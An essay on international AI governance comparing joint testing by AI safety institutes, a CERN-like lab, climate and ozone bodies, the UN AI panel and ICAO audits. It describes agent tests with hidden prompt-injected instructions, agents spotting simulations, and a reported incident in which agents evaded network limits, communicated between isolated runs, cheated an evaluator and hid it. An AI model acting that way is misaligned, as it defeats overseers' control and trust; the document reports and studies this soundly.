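| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
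| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three teams' scores on the maths problems at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

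The gap on SQuAD2.0 came instead from differences in prompting. The American team gave the model detailed instructions, had it reason step by step, and spent extra time improving the prompt. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had measured what the model can do with a lot of help, while the other two had measured what it does with little.

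Both kinds of difference would matter under an international agreement. If states had agreed to consult one another once a model scored 90% on the maths test, the model would have been just below the threshold in Singapore's first test and well above it in the American one. The SQuAD2.0 gap would be harder to deal with, because a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could choose the weaker prompt. An agreement would therefore have to specify how much effort testers must put into getting a model's best performance.

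### Ten languages, and a machine as the judge

In their next exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Singapore ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

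In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that on average 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best by up to about 14 points. A developer that tested only in English would therefore have overestimated its model's overall safety in most other languages and underestimated how well it protected privacy in them.

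A third AI model graded all the answers, and native speakers at the institutes then checked its grades. The AI judge and the native speakers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. They disagreed most often when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The tested model explained what such a test requires and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI judge passed the answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

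Some disagreements arose from differences between national laws. The Canadian institute, which checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation was harmless there. Designers of international tests for illegal uses therefore have to specify which country's law applies.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the UK led. It went faster than the pilot because the institutes had agreed on prompts and software beforehand, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported.

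### Testing agents

Nine of the ten members took part in the largest exercise so far, which dealt with AI agents. The results came out in July 2025 alongside a network meeting in Vancouver, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The United States does not appear among the participants, although the testers used a version of one cybersecurity benchmark that the American institute had built.

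Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass these, the agent had to complete the task and ignore the instruction.

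The agents did badly. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. In the language exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the best results in some categories had been around 99%. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

A low pass rate also does not show how dangerous an agent is, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and sometimes if it could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but thought this was because the agents were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less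 safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

AI judges had more trouble assessing agents than plain answers. One judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were too lenient in most languages. In a few cases, an agent seemed to detect that the task was a simulation, carried out the harmful request, and warned the user not to do such things in real life.

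The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on 119 hacking exercises, varying one setting at a time to see which ones changed the result. Changing the prompt, removing a tool or doubling the amount of text the agent could process made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. But faults in the test computers, such as missing files, turned up in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, so the test may have understated what both could do.

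The write-up itself contains errors. In the detailed results, model E gets worse as the testers increase the randomness of its output, while model F hardly changes. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both swap the two models. The French and Canadian annexes also give different English pass rates for the same agent, 60% and 57%. These errors do not affect the main conclusions, but an inspector's report that could lead to sanctions would need much more checking.

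### What joint tests can settle

Exercises like these can settle how to run a test, how to score it, and how far to trust an AI judge. The network put some of this into its first guidance document, completed around its 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI, the document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping records. Guidance on agents is still to come. Singapore AISI has run a follow-up exercise on agents that leak data during routine work, without any attacker involved.

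The joint testing exercises cannot show whether a company or a state keeps a promise. The institutes chose the models themselves, mostly ones that anyone can download, and published the main results without saying which model was which. In 2025 the network warned against treating its results as a verdict on whether a system is safe or fit for release. A company could pass every joint test with its public model, or a state could take part in every exercise, while training a far more dangerous model that no institute knows about.

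The network is also slow. It took about 20 months to go from its pilot to its first guidance document, and by then the field had shifted from models that answer questions to agents that take actions.

### Which research rivals can share

All ten members are on reasonably good terms with one another, so the network provides little evidence of whether rivals could work together. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI. The risks they identify, described in the first section, provide three criteria for judging shared work: whether it advances capabilities, exposes secrets or gives a partner an opportunity to do harm.

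The table applies these criteria to kinds of work that the network or its members do or might do. The answers are estimates based on the criteria and the joint tests, not findings by Bucknall and colleagues.

| What a state would share | Advances capabilities? | Exposes secrets? | Opportunity for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules and incident scales | Hardly | No | Hardly |
| Ordinary test questions | Hardly | No | Small, but developers could train models on them |
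| Techniques for getting the best out of a model | Somewhat | Sometimes | Some |
| Jailbreaks that still work | No | Yes, a company's weak points | Yes |
| Test questions about weapons | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods that make models more reliable | Yes | Often | Small |

The third row shows that even testing can carry risk. The American team put extra work into its SQuAD2.0 prompt and scored five to nine points higher than the other teams, and the same skill makes a model more useful to anyone who has it. Shared software can also have hidden flaws, but the network's main tools, Inspect and Moonshot, are open source, so every member can at least examine the code.

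The Canadian institute has proposed that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of training data, where a model could learn the answers and make the test worthless. Two rivals could adopt this rule without trusting each other much, but neither could then fully check the other's results on the most dangerous abilities.

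There is some evidence that researchers from rival countries can at least agree on what needs studying. In April 2025, Singapore hosted over 100 experts from universities, companies and governments, including Americans and Chinese, at a conference on AI safety. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the field into three parts: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. It also argues that competitors can cooperate on some evaluations, standards and verification methods because these give little competitive advantage, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

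By the criteria above, the first and last parts contain the most research that rivals could share. Research on building trustworthy systems is harder to share because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. The document lists priorities that individuals agreed on, and it commits no government to fund any of them. Research on verifying agreements has a history in nuclear arms control, which a later section covers.

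### A joint laboratory on the model of CERN

The institutes in the network do their own work and share what they learn. A joint laboratory would go further by employing its own scientists and owning equipment. Ho and colleagues call their proposed laboratory the AI Safety Project and cite CERN as a precedent.

CERN began work near Geneva in 1954 with 12 member states and now has more than twice as many. Each member has one vote in the governing Council, however much it pays. The Council decides on the programme and budget and appoints a director-general to run the laboratory. Members pay according to their national income and together provide more than a billion Swiss francs a year, of which Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. The founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

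CERN was quick to build for an international organisation. European governments set up a provisional council in 1952, and the first accelerator was running in 1957. CERN also worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War. But its members are almost all European, the United States is only an observer and China takes part through cooperation agreements, so it is not an example of rivals running a laboratory together as equals. In 2024, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine.

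A safety-only AI laboratory would study problems such as how to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, or how to stop an agent that has left its test environment. It would not try to build the most capable model itself. Ho and colleagues suggest it might work alongside similar efforts in industry.

People also use "CERN for AI" for projects that would build frontier models, and these need quite different rules. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. This project would be national rather than international, and would probably aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries. She recommends a board with legal authority to block new training runs, fixed points at which work must stop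 until staff can show that it is safe to continue, and an emergency channel to the president. Technical teams would have to report regularly, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities.

A safety-only laboratory could do without most of this, since it would not be creating the main danger. It would still need good security because it would hold advanced models and perhaps ways to break them. Her plan includes one team whose work would suit an international laboratory. That team would develop ways to verify limits on AI and seek foreign partners for common standards.

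Members might be tempted to turn a laboratory that studies companies' models into one that develops its own frontier models. If companies refused to provide their models, the staff could argue that they had to train their own, and governments paying large sums might want a useful product in return. A founding treaty could guard against this by capping the size of the laboratory's training runs, just as CERN's convention rules out military work.

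### Would it get the models and the people?

Ho and colleagues doubt that a safety laboratory would get enough access to models. CERN owns its accelerators, whereas the most advanced AI models belong to companies that have commercial and security reasons to protect them. A laboratory that could study only released models might miss problems that first appear during training or internal use.

The laboratory could get access to models in several ways. It could start with downloadable models, as the network did, since some questions about how models work can be answered without the newest one. It could also send its researchers to the companies, so that the models never leave their owners' computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which suggests that companies will give outsiders access when they see a reason to. Governments could also require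 companies by law to provide access.

These replies are fairly convincing for a laboratory run by allies but much weaker for one that includes both the United States and China. An American company that supports export controls and worries about model theft is unlikely to give Chinese government scientists the access it gives a chosen evaluator, and a Chinese company would have similar worries about Americans. A laboratory with both countries would probably have to limit its work to downloadable models, test methods and verification tools.

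The other objection is that a joint laboratory would draw safety staff away from frontier developers. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people with safety expertise were very scarce, and they questioned whether moving them was worthwhile. A safety researcher inside a company can examine a model before release and perhaps get it changed, whereas at a joint laboratory the same researcher might write a better paper, but about a model already on the market.

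The effect of moving a safety researcher from a company to a public laboratory depends on who uses the results. Suppose, with an invented number, that five companies build frontier models and none shares its safety research. A researcher who moves to a public laboratory and publishes everything then helps five companies instead of one, and could be only a fifth as productive without any overall loss. In practice the researcher would have to be more productive than that, because companies already publish some of their safety research and a general result may be less useful to each company than work on its own model.

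The laboratory could also avoid much of the problem by recruiting from universities and from countries without a frontier developer, training people from neighbouring fields such as computer security, and borrowing company researchers for a year at a time instead of hiring them. Borrowed researchers would bring up-to-date knowledge and take the laboratory's methods back to their companies. Because they would still work for the companies whose models they were studying, someone else would have to decide what the laboratory publishes about those models.

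## Scientific assessment: the climate and ozone bodies and the UN panel on AI

An assessment body needs fewer resources than a joint laboratory because it reviews existing research and reports the overall findings to governments, rather than producing new research. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988.

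### How the climate panel works

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Scientists, most of them nominated by governments, work unpaid in three groups that cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to cut emissions. For the 2021 physical science volume, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 references and addressed about 78,000 review comments. IPCC reports also give some everyday words a fixed meaning, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%.

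Each volume has a summary for policymakers, which delegates from up to 195 governments approve line by line, by consensus, with the authors present. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments cannot change the chapters, but they can keep material out of the summary. In 2014 they removed charts that sorted emissions by countries' income, although the charts stayed in the full report. The summary may set out what different policies would cost and achieve, but it does not recommend one.

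The main benefit of the procedure is that a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. The main drawback is that it is slow. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) puts the whole process at five to seven years, and also mentions the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise.

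A five-year report on AI that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would come out in late 2027. Such a delay matters less in climate science, because the physics stays the same between drafts. In AI, *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) cites a finding by the UN panel described below that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% to 88% in one year.

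### Ozone: assessment inside a treaty

Governments may ignore the IPCC's findings. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, by contrast, combines scientific assessment with binding limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The first version required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. The parties later agreed to end production almost entirely, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Every UN member state has joined.

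At least every four years, the parties to the Montreal Protocol review its limits with the help of expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. The technology and economics panel tells them which uses of a chemical have a workable substitute, so they know what they can ban without much hardship. If the parties then decide to speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already covers, a large enough majority can bind all of them, and no country has to ratify a new treaty.

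The protocol also bars its members from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and lost more as others joined. A fund helps developing countries pay to switch away from the chemicals. Together, the trade ban and the fund made joining more attractive, which inspectors alone could not have done.

Members report their production and trade every year. When one misses a target, a committee of ten parties examines the case and usually works out a plan for returning to compliance, often with money from the fund. The parties can also issue a caution or suspend some of the member's rights under the treaty, including trading rights. They negotiated the protocol quickly, and it took effect in January 1989, less than four years after the framework convention it builds on.

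### The CFC-11 case

Annual reports cannot reveal production that a government hides or does not know about, as happened with CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. But in May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues published measurements showing that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before.

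A slower fall in the amount of CFC-11 in the air can reveal new emissions. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys roughly 2% of the CFC-11 each year so, in round numbers, if the air holds 5,000 units, about 100 disappear annually. If the total falls by only 50, emissions that year must have been about 50. If it later falls by only 35 a year, emissions have risen to about 65.

The first 50 units need not mean that anyone cheated, because old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades. But leaks from an ageing stock should shrink, so a lasting rise needs another explanation. Montzka and colleagues estimated that actual annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. They thought new production was the likely cause, and their evidence pointed to eastern Asia.

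A year later, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues narrowed down the location. They used stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island, where CFC-11 readings jump when the wind blows from a place that emits it. They combined the readings with weather models and estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest, partly because much of the world had no station close enough.

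The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. China inspected factories, prosecuted some offenders and promised better monitoring. The treaty's members asked their experts for further analysis but did not suspend China's rights. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China had dropped sharply.

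This is a good result for a treaty that had no inspectors in the factories, but two features of the case make it an uncertain guide to AI. First, emissions began to rise around 2013, and the public learned of this about five years later. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, a country that cheats overtakes the paused leader within 12 months. Second, the culprits seem to have been companies breaking Chinese law, and Beijing could act against them without giving up anything it badly wanted. A government that ran a secret AI programme itself would have much less reason to shut it down.

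### What could play the part of the air for AI?

CFC-11 has no natural source that could account for the rise. It spreads around the world and lasts for about half a century, so scientists could measure it outside China without permission from anyone there, and China could not have removed it from the air. The measurements were therefore independent of China's own declarations and could contradict them.

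Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace, since a data centre's heat and power use do not show whether its chips are training anything. Chipmakers' sales records are a closer equivalent. If a few companies produce nearly all advanced chips, inspectors could compare the number sold with the number that states declare, much as ozone scientists compared emissions with declared production. A gap would reveal undeclared chips, but not how they were being used.

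Released models are another source of evidence, since any government can buy access and test them. An unexpected jump in ability might suggest that a developer had used more compute than it admitted. These tests would not cover unreleased models.

AI agents can also leave evidence on computers that their developer does not control, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's scientific panel on AI points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. Governments could therefore pool incident reports, as atmospheric scientists pool readings from their stations. The reports would help to reveal accidents and misuse, but they would probably not expose a secret breach of a limit on training. None of these sources can therefore fully replace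 the kind of evidence that atmospheric scientists get from the air.

### Paris: reporting without penalties

The Paris Agreement of 2015 falls between the IPCC and the Montreal Protocol. Each country chooses its own climate target and submits a new one every five years. Countries have no legal duty to reach their targets, but every two years they must publish a report on their emissions and progress, using common methods. Outside experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them.

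A committee deals with countries that fail to report. The agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it can offer help and publicize the failure but cannot impose a fine. The United States has left the agreement twice and faced no penalty under it.

An AI agreement of this type could ask governments to report large training runs and serious incidents in a standard format. This would be easier to negotiate than a limit, and other states could learn something from a missing report. Reporting alone would not solve the problem of false reports, since reviewers would mostly rely on what governments chose to submit.

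### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN already has an assessment body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and present it to the Dialogue. It may also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can regulate or enforce anything, and the panel covers only non-military AI.

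The panel has 40 members, no more than two from any country, whom the UN picked from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. In March 2026 they elected two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. AP (2026) lists two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Unlike the network of AI safety institutes, the panel includes researchers from both of the leading AI countries.

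In February, the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. According to the United Nations' record, the British delegate asked the panel to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements. China's priority was helping countries build up their own AI capacity.

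### The first report and the September brief

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. It covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. Ressa said that the members included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel sees no assurance that anyone can prevent advanced AI from causing harm, and it warns that many countries lack the means to evaluate the most capable systems themselves. Phillips concludes from the report that, without independent testing like that in the drug and aircraft industries, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

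The panel also warns that governments need scientific evidence to make good decisions about AI, but that conclusive evidence may come too late for them to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A rule that admits only findings with broad support makes this problem worse, because it favours what researchers have known for some time.

The panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, was a partial answer. The panel published it on 21 September, exactly two months after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a research group that tests AI models. It concluded that between May and July the agents had got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator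 and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel discussed two possible explanations for the incident. The less serious is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. If so, safeguards may stop working once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

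The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It stressed that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop more capable ones. The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but it makes no recommendations.

Two months is fast compared with the IPCC. The panel could work at this speed because the UN does not review or approve its findings. However, the panel has no right to demand company records. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had said nothing, and METR had not been able to investigate, the panel would have had very little to assess.

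### Can one report serve everybody?

Pouget and colleagues think that no single institution or process can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. A report backed by many governments carries more political weight but takes longer. Many countries care more about missing out on AI's benefits than about the dangers of the most advanced models, so a report that ignores the benefits may lose their support, but covering everything may make it unfocused. Peer-reviewed studies are more reliable than company data, but they are often out of date, and the newest information tends to be secret.

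In 2024 they therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. A separate body of independent scientists would write a narrow annual assessment of the risks from advanced AI.

The second type already exists as the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned at its AI summit in November 2023 with the backing of 28 countries and the EU. An interim version followed six months later, and the latest full edition is the 2026 report. Bengio chairs this report too, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

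| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors, approve the summary | Appoint the members | Send advisers, who may comment |
| Final say on the text | Governments, for the summary | The members | The chair |
| Time per report | Five to seven years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year |

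The UN did not follow the recommendation. It chose a broad subject but gave the work to independent scientists on a yearly schedule. Pouget and colleagues had warned about this combination, because a scientist-led report under the UN might say less about the risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The first worry seems exaggerated, since the September brief is narrow, quick and blunt about the danger. The second looks better founded, because no government has approved any of the panel's text and so none has to stand by it.

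If one of the two reports becomes too cautious or loses its funding, governments still have the other, although producing two reports with overlapping subjects may also seem wasteful. Bengio heads both, which makes them easier to coordinate but less independent of each other.

McNeil (2026) makes a different criticism in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. He argues that the panel cannot be purely scientific, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk involves political assumptions. The panel warns that a few companies and countries hold most of the power over AI, but it also wants AI to spread rapidly, which he argues would make poorer countries more dependent on the same companies. The objection is fair for questions such as how a country should attract investment. It is weaker for the question of what the agents did at Hugging Face,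 which evidence can largely settle.

### Does shared evidence lead to agreement?

Pouget and colleagues describe a shared scientific understanding as necessary for progress on problems such as climate change, but no guarantee of cooperation. The history of climate policy supports the second point. Since the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, it has expressed growing confidence in its findings, while yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60%. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

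The ozone record casts some doubt on the first half. Scientists had warned about CFCs since 1974, but when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers had not yet confirmed that these chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica. Governments needed some shared understanding to agree on a moderate cut, but not complete evidence, and they tightened the cut as the assessments came in.

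Differences in cost explain much of the contrast. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout the economy and replacing them would cause some groups large losses. AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies and countries lead the field, but it is closer to the climate case in that the technology to be limited is very valuable and has no obvious substitute. Military rivalry makes AI harder to limit than either, because a country that holds back may fear giving its rivals a strategic advantage, which was not a concern for countries that cut their use of CFCs.

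The first months of the UN panel fit this picture. The American and Chinese governments both had the panel's July report before the Security Council discussed AI in September. At that meeting, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation (CNews, 2026). Two months is too short for a fair test, but their disagreement did not seem to be mainly about the science.

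In late November a General Assembly committee approved a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue, despite objections from the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had proposed the text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to TASS. A Russian diplomat said that Western countries had particularly resisted the passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. European countries had welcomed the panel in February, so their votes probably reflected objections to those passages and to the sponsors more than doubts about the scientists. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

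The panel's next annual report will go to the second session of the Global Dialogue, which the UN plans to hold in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN* (2026). Governments can discuss the findings there, but the Dialogue has no limits on AI that they could tighten in response. The ozone panels were useful partly because governments already had a treaty they could amend when they read the reports. States that want AI assessments to be useful in the same way could begin with a modest commitment, such as common tests and incident reports for the most capable models, and agree beforehand on how they would revise it after a new assessment.

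## Common standards and audits: the International Civil Aviation Organization

Civil aviation has had common safety rules, and a routine for revising them, since the 1940s. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the rules and audits whether governments apply them. That makes it a verification body, but its auditors examine only the national regulators, which oversee the airlines.

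### Technical rules first

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan air travel after the war. The United States had a large lead in aircraft production and wanted airlines to be free to fly wherever they found passengers. Britain feared that American carriers would dominate the market and asked for an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The conference did not settle the dispute, so governments negotiated routes and fares in pairs, as Britain and the United States did in Bermuda in 1946.

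Meanwhile, the delegates agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences, which every airline needs to work the same way abroad as at home. After just over five weeks, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention. ICAO formally came into being in April 1947.

Questions such as who may buy advanced chips would be AI's equivalent of routes and fares. Governments could leave those questions to bilateral deals and still agree on how to test a model or report an incident.

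### How a rule reaches an airline

The convention has 19 annexes of technical standards, on subjects from pilot licences to accident investigation. ICAO's governing Council can amend them by a two-thirds vote, so a new standard does not need a new treaty. Each state then writes the standard into its own law, and its aviation authority licenses pilots, certifies airlines and inspects them.

A state that cannot or will not follow a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO of the difference so that other states know what to expect. For example, if a state lets its pilots fly with weaker medical checks than the standard requires, other states can refuse to let those pilots into their airspace.

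In return, states recognise one another's certificates for pilots and aircraft, as long as the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. Without this recognition, a Kenyan airliner flying to Paris would need French certificates as well as Kenyan ones. A certificate's reliability depends on the authority that issued it, but for about 50 years nobody checked those authorities systematically. Accidents rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began to audit all its members.

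### What the auditors find

According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, the auditors assess eight elements of a state's oversight, such as aviation law, trained staff and the inspection of licence holders. They work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 questions in the edition ICAO used until recently. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors.

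The average score across 159 states rose from 62.47% to 68.67% in the ten years to the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. By January 2026 the average had reached about 70%, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). The table shows some of the elements that make up the average.

| Element of state oversight | 2014, % | 2024, % |
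|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States are better at passing aviation laws than at fixing the problems their inspectors find, and they have hardly improved at fixing them in ten years. An audit of legislation alone would not have shown this. Only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for meeting their duty to notify differences.

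In 89 comparisons of a state's latest audit with its previous one, the score rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that audits help. That may be right, but the number of declines suggests that a good score soon goes out of date.

States can also raise their scores between audits. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023, and ICAO sent a team in April 2026 to check what it had done since, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Its score then rose to 91.45%, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Such visits focus on problems that the state says it has fixed, so a large rise is easier to achieve than in a full audit.

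The audits are infrequent. ICAO carried out 36 from 2022 to 2024, not counting narrower ones, and at that pace it would need about 16 years to audit all its members. In 2025 its teams identified 2,862 problems and closed 985, and seven visits were postponed, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). The programme's head wants to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has not yet decided anything. AI audits would need a much shorter cycle, because a regulator that could assess the models of 2024 may be unable to assess those of 2026.

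It is hard to say how much safer the audits have made flying. The rate of fatal accidents has fallen substantially since 1999, but ICAO itself also credits better technology and other safety measures.

### Where the pressure comes from

ICAO cannot fine or ground an airline. It publishes the audit scores and, in bad cases, announces a "significant safety concern", which means that a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic control properly. The pressure to comply comes mostly from other governments, which decide who may fly into their airspace.

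The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards. If one does not, the FAA can restrict that country's airlines or keep them out of the United States. The European Union has kept an air safety list since 2006, and can add a single airline or every airline that a state oversees.

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that the country's aviation authority had not properly checked the airlines it certified. Within months, Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines, and in June ICAO published a significant safety concern. In December the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. The EU also reviewed Thailand but decided not to ban its airlines. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority and recertified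 its international airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the country's rating until 2025.

The pressure took more than two years to produce its first result, and it worked on a country that depends heavily on tourism and had no reason to want unsafe airlines. Some states also need help to comply. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz staff on site, and the country resolved its significant safety concern.

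### Accidents and near misses

When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may take part. Under ICAO's rules, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Courts and regulators determine blame in separate proceedings. Investigators can use the flight recorders that airliners must carry, and should publish a final report within a year if possible.

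The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood a landing instruction and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those of other airlines.

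The FAA then set up a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has collected the reports and removed the names since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

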